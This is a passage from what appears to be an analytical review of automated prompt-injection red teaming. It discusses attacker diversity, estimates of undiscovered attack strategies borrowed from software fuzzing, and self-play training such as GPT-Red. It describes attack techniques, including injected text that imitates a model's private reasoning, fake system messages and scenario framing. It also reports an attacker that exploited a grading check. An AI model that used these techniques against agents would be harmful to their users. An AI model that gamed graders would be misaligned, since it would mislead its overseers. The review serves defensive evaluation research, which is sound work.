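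Part of the gap follows from the design. The exploit-only search could work only on candidates from the initial survey of the agent, done before any attack had run, so it could not add new consequences. The benefit of using both experts is also uncertain. Each expert proposes up to eight tests per round for eight rounds, so unless He, Mitra and colleagues doubled the quota for the single-expert searches, the combined search was allowed twice as many tests to find its 96.

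The 96 vulnerabilities involve 43 consequences and 40 environments but only six injection methods, so most of the variety lies in the consequences and environments. A single method that worked for every consequence in every environment could produce up to 43 × 40 = 1,720 unique vulnerabilities. The count of unique vulnerabilities is useful to a developer who has to protect every tool and inbox, but it is a poor measure of how many strategies the attacker can use.

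The choice of attacker model affected how evenly the attacks were spread across consequences, but not across methods. Evenness across consequences was 0.90 with Gemini 3.7 Flash as the attacker and 0.59 with the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, while evenness across methods was about 0.77 for both. On AgentDyn, one of the two benchmarks, the smaller model had the higher attack success rate, 42.3% compared with 37.8%.

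ASR and coverage can also rank defences differently. On AgentDojo, PI-Guard reduced ASPIRE's ASR from 52.4% to 42.0%, while MELON reduced it only to 51.0%. But ASPIRE found more unique vulnerabilities against PI-Guard (84) than against MELON (78), though the difference is small enough that another run might reverse it. ASPIRE used all six methods against both defences, so neither eliminated a method.

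### The weakest class and techniques missing from the list

Leaving attack classes out of a test can only overstate robustness, because the model may be weakest against one of them. Damianakis and Psounis cite a Google DeepMind case in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios at 150 attempts, but only 36% when the attacker had to use a single technique, making hostile text look like a new turn in the conversation. The general attacker could have used that technique too, so an attacker that is free to try anything may still miss the weakest point.

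Even the target's lowest survival rate against any single class of attack can overstate its robustness. Suppose one class breaks 40 of 100 scenarios and another breaks a different 40. The target survives 60% of scenarios against either class alone, but only 20% against an attacker who can use both.

A technique count doesn't show which class is weakest, however, because a technique that broke one scenario adds as much to the count as one that broke three hundred. PIMiner and Climbing the Hill both cover all six classes on AgentDojo, but each had only one success in scenario framing, the class that includes fiction and role play, compared with 16 for the full AutoPI search. To find the weakest class, a tester would have to run a full search within each class and compare the survival rates.

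In *SoK*, Damianakis and Psounis labelled the attacks in four common agent benchmarks and found that each covered two to four of the six attack classes, and none contained an attack based on scenario framing. Obfuscation appeared in 5% of attack templates from published benchmarks but in 69% of those from a competition in which people attacked a defended email assistant.

The argument about the weakest class protects a tester only against missing techniques that are already on the list. On AgentDojo, the full AutoPI search missed three techniques (fragmentation, rewording and emotional appeals), but each worked for at least one rival, so the four attackers together covered all 34. A tester with only AutoPI's results might have thought that Qwen3.6-35B resisted those three. A tester with the combined results would see 100% coverage, but neither tester could tell whether there were techniques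 outside the list.

The labelling makes a new technique hard to notice. The language model that applies PIAtlas chooses from a closed set of classes. A text that fits none of the other five goes into the first, instruction manipulation, because every injection gives some instruction. An attack that worked in a new way could therefore be labelled as a plain command. PIAtlas also requires a new class to appear in at least three independent public sources or disclosed incidents. This keeps the list stable, but a red team's first discovery of a new class can't count as a new class.

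Damianakis and Psounis present the six classes as a hypothesis that new attacks could refute. They compared PIAtlas with 1,488 categories from 44 earlier schemes and found none that needed a seventh class. This is good evidence that the classes cover attacks people have already described, but automated search is most valuable when it finds new ones. They also set aside 709 of the categories because those concern other matters, such as delivery. According to *SoK*, delivery was decisive in many real incidents, for instance when attackers hid instructions in web-page comments. An attacker could use all 34 techniques without trying any of these delivery methods.

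A first step would be to read a sample of successful attacks and look for anything the labels don't explain. Estimating how many categories a search has yet to find requires different statistics, which software testers already use.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

A comparison between a search for variety and a search for success has to give both the same target and the same goals. ASPIRE's comparison with three other attackers didn't meet this condition. It reports ASRs of at most 0.7% for the others and up to 54.1% for ASPIRE, but the others had to achieve fixed goals during fixed user tasks, while ASPIRE chose the harm and wrote the user's request, so it could choose easy goals.

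The judge's errors also have to be similar for both attackers. If α is the true success rate, Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected measured rate as:

E[ASR] = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

TPR is the share of real successes that the judge accepts, and FPR is the share of failures it wrongly accepts. Suppose two attackers both succeed half the time. If the judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 on the first attacker, the measured success rate is 60%. If it has a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on the second, the measured rate is 46%. The judge is right 80% of the time in both cases, so comparing its accuracy on the two attackers would not reveal this bias. Technique labels need the same check, because one false label can add a technique to an attacker's total. An attacker with more successes also has more chances to receive a false label.

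Both attackers should also have the same budget, including training, and the same stopping rule. AutoPI stops at the first success in a scenario and tries obfuscation late, so it probably undercounts the obfuscation techniques that work. Running every search to the end of its budget would remove this order effect.

Attackers can rank differently at equal budgets than at equal numbers of successes, and Gotelli and Colwell say it isn't always clear which basis for comparison is more appropriate. For red teaming, the choice can depend on the purpose. A developer testing a target wants to know how many techniques a given amount of computing will uncover, so the budgets should match and every success should count. If the developer is instead building a training set of 1,000 attacks, the comparison should use samples of 1,000. The decisive test would then be to train the same agent on each sample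 and attack it again, which Damianakis and Psounis have not yet done.

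## Software fuzzing and estimates of what a stalled search has missed

Fuzzing is the automated search for inputs that crash a program. A fuzzer generates huge numbers of inputs, often by making random changes to sample files, runs the program on each one and records the crashes, some of which come from security flaws. By August 2023, Google's OSS-Fuzz service had found 10,000 vulnerabilities and 36,000 bugs in 1,000 open-source projects, according to Lee and Böhme, in *When Should We Stop Testing?*

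A fuzzer can run forever, but its discoveries slow down. Someone then has to decide whether the program is nearly free of bugs or the fuzzer is stuck. The time since the last discovery is a poor guide. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, ran a fuzzer called AFL on an image-processing library for a week and counted the distinct paths that its inputs took through the code. AFL found 4,944 paths in the first 12 hours and only about 150 in the next 12. Yet the newest path was 18 minutes old after 12 hours and only 31 seconds old after 24, which might have suggested that the search was speeding up.

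Böhme proposed treating software testing as a wildlife survey. Each input is an animal, and the path it takes through the program is its species. In red teaming, each successful attack would be an animal and its strategy the species. A discovery curve plots the number of species found against the number of animals caught. It climbs quickly while common species turn up and flattens when mostly rare ones remain. Ecologists have formulas that use the rarest species already caught to estimate how much further the curve would rise.

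### The next discovery and the total

Let n be the number of successful attacks so far and S the number of strategies among them. Let f1 be the number of strategies seen exactly once, known as singletons, and f2 the number seen exactly twice, known as doubletons. The Good–Turing estimate of U, the chance that the next success uses a new strategy, is:

U ≈ f1/n

Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised the Good-Turing estimate while breaking German naval codes, according to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*. If the n successes are put in random order, the last one uses a new strategy only if no other success shares that strategy. The chance of that is f1/n, where f1 is the number of strategies that appear exactly once. The next success should have about the same chance of being new, as long as the order of the successes doesn't matter.

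The Chao1 estimate of the total number of strategies, Ŝ, is:

Ŝ = S + f1²/(2·f2)

Böhme's version also multiplies the last term by (n − 1)/n, which hardly matters when n is large. The last term estimates f0, the number of strategies not yet seen. Suppose every rare strategy turns up an average of λ times in a run of this length. The numbers of rare strategies seen zero times, once and twice are then roughly in the ratio 1 : λ : λ²/2, so f1 = λ·f0 and f2 = λ²·f0/2. Substituting these into f1²/(2·f2) gives f0. If some rare strategies are much rarer than others, the true f0 is larger than this estimate, so Chao1 is best treated as a lower bound.

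Suppose an attacker has 7,000 successes in 12 strategies, of which three appeared once and two appeared twice. The chance that the next success is new is 3/7,000, or about 0.04%, which means one discovery in roughly 2,300 successes. The estimated total is 12 + 9/4, or about 14, so about two strategies are missing. A related formula forecasts how many new strategies another m successes would bring:

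f0·[1 − (1 − f1/(n·f0 + f1))^m]

With f0 = 2.25 and m = 7,000, the answer is 1.7, so doubling the length of the run should uncover one or two more strategies. That might be worthwhile for a developer who is measuring the target, but strategies this rare would add little to a training set. Ecologists advise against forecasting beyond double the current sample.

In Böhme's week-long run of AFL, Chao1 underestimated the number of unseen paths by a factor of nearly three. After 24 hours, AFL had 95 singletons and 42 doubletons, from which Chao1 estimated that about 107 paths remained unseen. AFL found about 300 more in the next six days. Even so, the estimated total was only 4% too low.

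### A few labels decide the answer

In the example with 7,000 successes, both estimates depend on just seven attacks, the three singletons and the two pairs. If the model that labels strategies mistakenly puts one attack from a pair into a common strategy, f1 becomes 4, f2 becomes 1, and the estimated total rises from 14 to 20. If it instead wrongly assigns one success in every thousand, each to its own new strategy, it adds seven false singletons, and the estimate becomes 19 + 10²/4 = 44.

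Fuzzing largely avoids this problem because a program records the path each input takes. Böhme's method requires an input to belong to the same species every time, which a language model's labels don't guarantee. A tester can check seven attacks by hand in a few minutes. That would remove false singletons, but it wouldn't find a new strategy that the labeller had classified as an old one.

Attacks with several labels cause a different error. If one injection contains three techniques that appear nowhere else, it adds three singletons, although only one success was new. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) found the same problem in fuzzing, where one input can reach hundreds of new pieces of code. It replaces f1 with the number of inputs that contain at least one singleton. On eight programs, this reduced the typical error to a fifth of its size. A tester who stopped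 when the estimated risk reached a chosen level would have wasted seven times as long with the ordinary estimate. The correction would matter for PIMiner, whose successful injections averaged 5.2 techniques on one benchmark, but it makes no difference when each attack has a single label.

### An estimate describes one search

These formulas estimate what the same search would find if it continued. Böhme compares a fuzzer to a net, which may not trap species smaller than its mesh. *Reachable Coverage* (Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) uses its title term for the amount of code within a fuzzer's search space. *STADS* gives an upper limit on the chance that the next input exposes a bug, but that limit applies only within this space.

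The three invented attackers from the introduction illustrate this for red teaming. Each succeeded 1,000 times against the same target. Attacker A used one strategy every time, B used 20 strategies 50 times each, and C used one strategy 981 times and 19 others once each.

| Attacker | Strategies found | Singletons | Chance that the next success is new | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0% | 1 |
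| B | 20 | 0 | 0% | 20 |
| C | 20 | 19 | 1.9% | 191 |

C has no doubletons, so its total comes from a variant of Chao1 that adds f1(f1 − 1)/2. That total, 191, exceeds the 25 strategies on the tester's list because the formula doesn't use the list.

By these estimates, A's search is just as complete as B's, although B found 19 strategies that A missed. If A ran for longer and produced another 9,000 copies of the same attack, the estimated total would stay at 1 but look better supported, because it would rest on ten times as many successes. An attacker that has collapsed onto a few strategies therefore produces the most reassuring estimates.

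Something similar happened in the two AutoPI searches described earlier, which used the same model. The search that reworked a single attack stopped at 20 techniques, while the other reached 31. No formula applied to the first search's results could have recovered the techniques that only the second found, because these estimates extrapolate from how a search has sampled so far.

Chao1 can be far too low even as an estimate of what the same search would find if it continued. In the reuse model of strategy libraries, the supply of strategies is unlimited, but a long run has about α singletons and α/2 doubletons. With α = 3, the Chao1 estimate is therefore about three remaining strategies, however many the attacker has found.

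The estimates are still useful for deciding when to stop a particular search. *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Lee and colleagues) gives the example of ending a run when it finds fewer than 10 new branches, or alternative routes through the code, in 15 minutes. A red team could set a similar minimum rate for new strategies, and would have reason to change the attacker or empty its store when a search fell below it.

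### When the search changes as it runs

Both formulas assume that each species keeps the same chance of turning up throughout the run. AFL breaks this assumption because it saves any input that reaches new code and makes further changes to it, so one discovery makes related ones more likely. Fuzzing researchers call the resulting error adaptive bias.

Böhme tested the effect on six programs, with ten runs of 100 hours on each. On the image library, the curve appeared to level off for the first 18 hours, and then some runs suddenly found many more paths. On libxml2, an XML parser, AFL had found an average of 6,672 paths after 48 hours. By the Chao1 estimate, this was 67% of the total, which implies a total of about 9,900. After 800 hours, AFL had found 10,846. The estimate was too low, but it correctly indicated that the search was far from finished.

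For four of the six programs, the estimated total came within 10% of the run's 100-hour estimate in the first 12 hours. Böhme used the 100-hour estimate as the true total, which was unknown. The error therefore had to reach zero by the end of the run, so its decline is weak evidence that the method works. Böhme argues that the bias fades because discoveries become rarer, leaving the fuzzer with less new information to act on.

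*Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) later analysed adaptive bias mathematically and introduced two new classes of estimators to deal with it. Another proposal is to trust an estimate only once f1 has fallen to the level of f2. Its proponents argue that by then the fuzzer's feedback no longer makes much difference and the number of unseen species is at most f1. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, February 2026) sets out a plan to test this by comparing fuzzers that use feedback with fuzzers that don't, and by using artificial programs for which the amount of reachable code is known.

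Waiting for f1 to equal f2 would not protect a red team against a collapsed attacker. Attackers A and B both meet this condition because neither has any singletons or doubletons.

Adaptation also tends to have the opposite effect in red teaming. AFL's feedback favours inputs that reach new code, while an attacker rewarded only for success learns to repeat what already works. In the example with 7,000 successes, suppose all three singletons appeared among the first 100, before training had narrowed the attacker. The current chance of a discovery could then be close to zero instead of the Good–Turing estimate of 0.04%. If all three appeared among the last 100, the recent novelty rate would be 3%, or 70 times the estimate. The estimate is the same in both cases because it ignores the order of the successes. A tester should therefore also report the novelty rate in successive blocks.

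A red team could easily adapt Attanayake and colleagues' comparison by running the same attacker with and without its training and stored samples, then comparing the two estimated totals. If the total were higher without them, the loop's own feedback would probably be causing the stall.

### The rising cost of each discovery

More computing power finds the same bugs faster but helps much less in finding new ones. *Fuzzing* (Böhme and Falk, 2020) analysed more than four CPU-years of runs on almost 300 programs. With twice as many machines, a fuzzer found the same bugs in half the time. But finding linearly more new bugs in a fixed time required exponentially more machines. If the first extra bug takes twice as many machines, the second takes four times as many and the tenth takes 1,024 times as many.

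No one ran these larger fleets. Their results were calculated by dividing the times from recorded runs by the number of machines, which assumes that the machines share every discovery instantly. Real fleets would do worse, so they would probably need more machines or time than calculated.

This pattern can arise because some bugs are much easier to trigger than others. Suppose each bug is half as likely to turn up as the one before. Doubling the number of inputs then tends to reveal about one more bug, while the easier ones turn up twice as often. A red team that gives the same attacker more computing power should likewise expect many more successes but few new strategies.

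The reuse model produces the same kind of curve through imitation alone, whatever weaknesses the target has. A discovery curve that rises with the logarithm of effort therefore doesn't show whether the remaining weaknesses are hard to find or the attacker is repeating itself.

### Whether coverage predicts faults

Most fuzzing runs find few bugs, so testers often instead measure code coverage, the share of a program's code that the tests run. A test can't find a bug in code it never runs. But it can run faulty code without triggering the fault, so high coverage doesn't guarantee that the tests find many bugs.

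*Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014) measured how many small, artificial faults were caught by 31,000 test suites for five large Java programs. Each suite was a random sample of the tests the developers had written. Coverage and the number of faults caught were closely related, with rank correlations between 0.79 and 0.95. But larger suites cover more code and catch more faults, and among suites of the same size the correlation was usually low to moderate. For one program it fell from about 0.85 to almost zero, while for another it stayed between 0.46 and 0.85.

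They treated any fault that the developers' full suite missed as undetectable, which excluded up to 35% of the faults in a program. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), including Holmes, later questioned this way of controlling for size and found a very strong correlation in their own experiments. In red teaming, the number of attempts corresponds to suite size, which is another reason to compare attackers at equal budgets.

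Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022), in *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, ran a larger study using real bugs. They tested ten fuzzers on 24 programs, with 20 runs of 23 hours for each combination. The fuzzers produced 341,595 bug reports. Automatic grouping reduced these to 409 apparent bugs, and two engineers then found that only 235 were distinct. That is about 1,450 reports per distinct bug, and the automatic grouping had overcounted by 74%.

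Böhme and colleagues found that as a fuzzer covered more code during a run, it also found more bugs, with an average correlation of 0.91. But when they ranked the fuzzers by coverage and by bugs found, the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.50. Both figures can hold because coverage and the number of bugs found grow during almost any run, whichever fuzzer is better. The researchers also point out that a fuzzer can keep finding bugs after its coverage has stopped rising. In an earlier study they cite, more than half the bugs appeared in the last two-thirds of the run, while branch coverage rose only from 90% to 94%.

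The rankings may disagree because bug counts themselves rank fuzzers unreliably, as Madadi, Lee and colleagues (2026) suspected in *In Bugs We Trust?*. They repeatedly split the test programs into two random halves, ranked the fuzzers on each half and measured how well the rankings agreed. They used the 2022 data, from a platform called FuzzBench, and new runs on Magma, a collection of programs with known bugs.

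| Ranking on one half | Ranking on the other half | Agreement on FuzzBench | Agreement on Magma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Coverage | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Bugs found | Bugs found | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| Coverage | Bugs found | 0.63 | 0.61 |

On FuzzBench, coverage on one half predicted the bug ranking on the other half better than bug counts did. Bugs were so sparse that one or two could change a fuzzer's rank. On Magma, where bugs are more plentiful, coverage and bug counts predicted the ranking about equally well. The 2022 figure of 0.50 is therefore weaker evidence against coverage than it first seemed.

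For red teaming, this suggests that a ranking based on a handful of rare successes, like the one against Claude Haiku 5.5, may be less reliable than one based on broader coverage. But code coverage records which parts of the target ran, while technique coverage records how the attacks were written. Ball and colleagues' work on internal activations suggests that two techniques may exploit the same weakness, so covering both could reveal no more than covering one.

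Researchers could use Madadi and colleagues' method to test how much this matters. They could rank several attackers by technique coverage on half of a set of targets, then rank them on the other half by the number of separate repairs needed to stop each attacker's successes. Close agreement between the two rankings would justify using technique coverage as a stand-in for weaknesses found.

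## GPT-Red, Gemini and searches against a changing target

The estimates borrowed from fuzzing assume that the program under test stays the same. Developers of language models retrain the target on the attacks they find, so a strategy that once worked may stop working, which can push the attacker to look for a new one. Retraining also makes the attacker's success rate harder to interpret, because the rate depends on two changing models.

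### One defender or many

OpenAI's GPT-Red, published in July 2026, is the largest attacker known to have trained against opponents that learn. Wallace and colleagues started it from GPT-5.5 and trained it with roughly as much compute as was used for the reinforcement learning of a recent production model.

In each training episode, the program picks a task, a defender model and one place where hostile text could reach it, such as an email or a search result. GPT-Red receives a goal, for instance to make the defender send private data elsewhere. It drafts attacks, tests them on the defender and revises them based on what the defender does. Only the final attack counts, and it gets no reward if it alters something a real outsider couldn't control. Otherwise, GPT-Red receives a reward if the defender carries out the goal, and the defender receives one if it resists and finishes the user's task.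 Both models then learn from the result.

A defender that learns should make a strategy less rewarding once the attacker overuses it. In smaller controlled runs, the attacker's success rate dipped when the defender learned to block a strategy and recovered when the attacker moved on to another. The attacker made crude attempts to override the system message early on, and only later used a more elaborate strategy in which the injected text imitates the defender's private reasoning.

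In preliminary experiments with a single learning defender, however, attackers often collapsed onto a narrow class of strategies, which is partly why the final method uses many defenders. Damianakis and Psounis write that GPT-Red itself collapsed, but this happened only in those trial runs. Attackers trained against a frozen defender were also more likely to collapse than those in self-play, and they did well mainly against that defender. Wallace and colleagues give no figures for either comparison.

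Adding defenders helps because one strategy may not beat them all. Suppose an attacker can use strategies A, B and C against three defenders. The first resists only A, the second only B and the third only C. An attacker that always uses A beats the second and third defenders but not the first. To beat all three, it has to identify which defender it is facing and switch to B for the first, but it never needs C. A population of defenders rewards an attacker for having enough strategies to beat every member, which may be far fewer than the number that would work.

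Wallace and colleagues tested this by training an attacker against nine frozen defenders, then trying the attacks found for each defender on the other eight. The attacks didn't always transfer, which they take as a sign that the attacker had found different strategies for different models. But an attack can also fail to transfer because its exact wording happens to suit one model, so the test doesn't measure how many strategies the attacker found. The result still suggests that differences between defenders can encourage tailored attacks even when no defender is learning.

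The researchers judged the diversity of the finished GPT-Red's attacks by reading them. They report strong diversity, even among attempts in the same environment, and print eight random examples, but they give no diversity score.

Other details in the paper suggest that a single run can still specialise. Three of the test sets for GPT-5.6 come from separate attacker runs. One run specialised in imitated reasoning, another in fake conversations with false system messages, and the third in short messages with odd formatting or mixed languages. The researchers may have steered these runs, since they found that GPT-Red follows guidance on strategy well. If they didn't, each run settled on its own pattern, as RL-Hammer's runs did.

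Some of the oddly formatted messages exploited the test instead of the model. In one, the system message bans symbols and pictograms, and the attacker asks for a reply in Chinese, which the checking program counts as a violation. A tester counting strategies would have recorded a new one, although the target had no weakness to repair.

### What 84% and 0.05% measure

GPT-Red's two headline results have different denominators. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red: Unlocking Self-Improvement for Robustness* (2026), the model succeeded on 84% of scenarios in a prompt-injection challenge, compared with 13% for human testers. The target was GPT-5.1, which had not been trained on attacks from GPT-Red or its precursors.

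The scenarios come from OpenAI's own copy of a public competition, the source of the IPI Arena benchmark. Gray Swan, an AI security company, reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios, and that 8,648 attempts succeeded. Neither percentage matches a whole number of scenarios out of 41 (34 would be 83% and 35 would be 85%), so OpenAI must have used a different number of scenarios or averaged over several attacks. Wallace and colleagues call the measure an average attack success rate, which makes averaging more likely.

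Part of GPT-Red's lead comes from testing its drafts. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human testers when it couldn't test drafts and much better when it could, though GPT-Red still did better. The result measures how strong the attacks are but not how varied, since one strategy that works everywhere would score 100%. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red misses.

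In the other headline result, only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of the GPT-5.6 family. In a direct injection, the user tries to override the developer's instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) divides successes by total queries to the defender, so 0.05% means one success in 2,000 queries. If queries succeeded independently, an attacker with 1,000 queries would still break a scenario 39% of the time (1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰).

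Indirect injections, the kind used in the comparison with people, succeeded far more often. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports rates of 3.77% for Sol and 3.32% and 2.94% for the cheaper Terra and Luna. Sol's indirect rate is about 75 times its direct rate of 0.05%. At 3.77% per query, 50 independent queries per scenario would break about 85% of scenarios. The true share would probably be lower because successes usually cluster in the easier scenarios, but the calculation shows that treating the drop from 84% to 0.05% as progress would be very misleading.

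Running GPT-Red against successive models in the same setting gives a fairer comparison. Wallace and colleagues did this for indirect injections, starting with GPT-5.3. The average success rate fell with each model and was below 4% for GPT-5.6.

### Three explanations for a falling success rate

The target may have become harder to attack in general. It may instead have learned this attacker's habits, or the attacker may have run out of ideas that work. The success rate can't tell these apart, because it is an average over strategies:

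ASR = Σ_k q_k · s_k

Here q_k is the share of attempts that use strategy k, and s_k is the share of those attempts that succeed. Suppose an attacker uses strategy A in 95% of attempts and B in 5%, and each works 40% of the time. The ASR is then 40%, but some months later it is 2%.

If the target has improved in general, both strategies may now work 2% of the time. If it has learned to resist only A, A never works and B still works 40% of the time, so the overall success rate is 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 2%. If the attacker has run out of new attacks that work, the target may not have changed. The attacker might spend 95% of its attempts on new ideas that fail and only 5% on A, which also gives 2%.

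Testers can check whether an attacker is exhausted by running it against an older, frozen target, because an exhausted attacker will now do badly there too. To find out whether the new target has improved in general or only against one attacker's usual methods, they need attacks that it wasn't trained against. These can come from a fresh attacker, human testers or strategies kept out of training. The attacks should mostly fail if the improvement is general, and succeed if it is limited to the original attacker's methods. A fresh attacker might also fail because it is weak, so testers should first confirm that it can break the older target.

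OpenAI ran versions of three of these four tests:

| Test | What OpenAI did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Older target | Replayed GPT-Red's attacks on several earlier GPT-5 models | They succeeded up to nearly twice as often on the earlier ones |
| Human testers | Replayed attacks that people had written for the 2025 competition | GPT-5.6 resisted all of them, after a correction for one grading error |
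| Held-out attacks | Kept back the strongest half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks, one dataset from each domain, and all agentic coding tasks | GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89%, depending on the set |
| Fresh attacker | None reported against GPT-5.6 | |

GPT-Red's success on older models shows that it still worked as an attacker. This doesn't prove that it was still finding new strategies, because old strategies could be enough to beat older models.

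The human attacks are better evidence of general improvement, since GPT-Red didn't write them. But they were saved texts from 2025 that weren't written for GPT-5.6, so they don't test how it handles a person who can change approach after each failure.

The held-out attacks differ from the training attacks in strength, dataset or domain, but not necessarily in strategy. The stronger half of GPT-Red's attacks could use the same strategies as the weaker half and just execute them better. Holding out every attack that imitates the defender's reasoning, for example, would have been a clearer test. GPT-5.6 resists that strategy well, with 95.9% robustness on a test set of such attacks, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1. We would expect this if the training worked on a known strategy, so it can't show how GPT-5.6 would respond to an unknown one.

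The missing test matters because GPT-5.6 trained on GPT-Red's attacks, and several earlier models had trained on attacks from GPT-Red's precursors. GPT-Red had finished training before it wrote the attacks for GPT-5.6. It could revise its drafts during a test, but it never learned from a long series of attempts against the hardened model. Bullwinkel and colleagues' defender had become almost immune to one test set while older jailbreaks still succeeded against it 24% of the time, so GPT-5.6 could also resist GPT-Red's attacks and remain vulnerable to others. OpenAI could check by training a second attacker, from a different starting model, against GPT-5.6.

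Exhaustion alone therefore doesn't explain the fall well, and the human attacks suggest that some of the improvement is general. How much of it is specific to GPT-Red is unknown.

Changing the judge can also lower the rate. OpenAI updated its direct-injection environments to remove ambiguous cases and make the grader harder to trick. That should eliminate false successes, such as the request for a reply in Chinese, even if the attacker and target stay the same. Results from before and after such an update aren't comparable unless the tester regrades both sets.

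### Google's reward for new techniques

Google rewards the system that attacks Gemini 4 for fundamentally different manipulation techniques, not for new wordings, according to Damianakis and Psounis, who cite Google's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

Under such a reward, an attacker should gain nothing by adding a question about socks to the start of an old attack. But the reward requires judging whether a technique is new, and the language model that judged RL-Hammer's strategies failed to do this. Damianakis and Psounis also object that frontier developers either judge diversity by inspection or use strategy sets that are unpublished or partly specific to one target. Outsiders therefore can't compare the coverage of Google's attacker with that of AutoPI or PIMiner.

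They also cite the Google report for the result that Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general search in 60% of scenarios but a search confined to one technique in only 36%. The general search may have been less effective because it settled on other techniques and neglected the one that worked best, or because it spread its 150 attempts too thinly. If it had divided them equally among 30 techniques, each would have had only five. A reward for new techniques would help with the first problem but could make the second worse. A developer can find out which problem applies by counting how many attempts the general search made with each technique.

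### Repairing the target during the search

In *Active Attacks*, Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) repair the target during the search so that old discoveries stop being useful. Their attacker learns by reinforcement learning and collects prompts that work. The researchers periodically train the target to refuse those prompts, then continue the search against the repaired target. The attacker finds the easy weaknesses first and has to move on to harder ones as the easy ones disappear.

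Under the idealised formula for a reward-trained attacker, p(y) ∝ p0(y)·exp(r(y)/β), repairing the target can change which strategy the attacker favours, even without a diversity reward. Suppose strategies A and B start out equally common, A succeeds 60% of the time and B 30%, and β is 0.1. At the optimum, the attacker uses A about 20 times as often as B, because exp(0.3/0.1) is about 20. If a repair cuts A's success rate to 5%, the attacker uses B about 12 times as often as A at the new optimum.

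The better a repair generalises, the more the next attack has to differ from the last. If the target has learned only to recognise certain phrases, the easiest way to succeed again is to reword the same strategy. The attacker may then try many wordings of one strategy, even though each repair appears to force a new discovery.

Yun and colleagues measured the breadth of their attacks indirectly, by testing each attacker against a target trained on a rival's prompts. Their method succeeded 31.28% of the time, compared with 0.07% for the GFlowNet method it builds on, and used about 6% more computation. Its attacks evidently included many that training on the older method's prompts hadn't prepared a target for. But some of the gap may come from attacks that were stronger rather than more varied, because those found late in the search had already beaten a partly repaired target.

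In Self-RedTeam, the target learns continuously. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, train one model as both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a harmful request to get past the defender, which then answers it. A judge model scores the exchange, and one side's gain is the other's loss.

They prove that if this game reaches a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone, the defender answers every possible prompt safely. Let r be the judge's score, which the defender tries to raise and the attacker tries to lower, and let a plain refusal score 0. Writing a* and d* for the equilibrium behaviour of attacker and defender, for any prompt y:

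r(y, d*) ≥ r(a*, d*) ≥ r(a*, refusal) = 0

The first inequality holds because the attacker would otherwise switch to y. The second holds because the defender could always refuse. "Safe" here means safe according to the judge, so the judge's mistakes carry over into the guarantee.

Novelty collapse undermines the first inequality in practice. The proof assumes that the attacker will switch to any prompt that works better, but a collapsed attacker may never try one. Training can then appear to reach an equilibrium because the defender beats every prompt the attacker writes, even though other prompts would still work. Using one model for both roles could add to the problem, because the model gets no training as defender against strategies it never generates as attacker.

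In their experiments, self-play produced attacks that were 21.8% more diverse than those of an attacker trained against a static defender. The attacker facing the static defender started with scattered attacks but later converged on a few patterns, even when it received different requests. Letting each side reason privately before writing during training also increased diversity by 45.3%. Both figures are based on embeddings, so they don't measure how many different strategies the attackers used.

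The defenders improved too. Liu and colleagues report that they were 65.5% more robust on WildJailbreak, a set of adversarial requests, than defenders trained on static attacks. This is evidence that the extra variety was useful, though the self-play defenders may also have benefited from facing stronger attacks.

These results can be consistent with OpenAI's trial runs, in which attackers often collapsed against a single learning defender, and with Tava's small experiment, in which a learning defender only delayed the narrowing. Liu and colleagues compared a learning defender with a static one, and an attacker can do better against the learning defender while still becoming less varied than it was at the start. Wallace and colleagues also found more collapse when only the attacker learned. A changing target seems to help, and a varied group of targets may help more, but nobody has yet compared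 a static target, a changing target and a varied group using the same attacker and a count of strategies.

### Going round in circles

An attacker that keeps changing strategy may just be reusing old ones. In the example with strategies A and B, the repair makes A fail, so the attacker switches to B. If the next repair uses only recent attacks, the target learns to resist B and may lose its resistance to A. Once A's success rate returns to 60%, the attacker switches back to A. The two models can repeat this cycle indefinitely, and the success rate will rise and fall in a way that looks healthy even though the attacker finds no new strategies after B.

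As with PIPETTE's dictionary, a novelty measure has to cover the whole history, or it will count every return to an old attack as a discovery. Training the defender on old attacks as well as new ones makes returning to the old ones less effective, and Yu and colleagues did this in DACE to prevent forgetting. Keeping old defenders in the population helps prevent forgetting in the attacker, because it has to keep beating them. GPT-Red's opponents included OpenAI's past models up to GPT-5.5.

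A tester can detect cycling by saving copies of the attacker and defender at different stages of training, then running every saved attacker against every saved defender. If both sides are making progress, later attackers should beat earlier defenders at least as well as earlier attackers did. If they are cycling, the latest attacker may beat the current defender but fail against one from several stages ago.

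Wallace and colleagues ran this test on one direct-injection task. Later attackers were almost always better than earlier ones at breaking defenders from every stage, which is good evidence that the attacker wasn't losing its ability to break them.

The test still can't rule out collapse. An attacker that abandoned all its old strategies for one that beats every saved defender would produce the same pattern. Imitated reasoning could be such a strategy, since GPT-Red's developers say it works on a wide range of models. Labelling the successful attacks in each pairing by strategy would show whether the later attackers had added new strategies to their old ones or replaced them.
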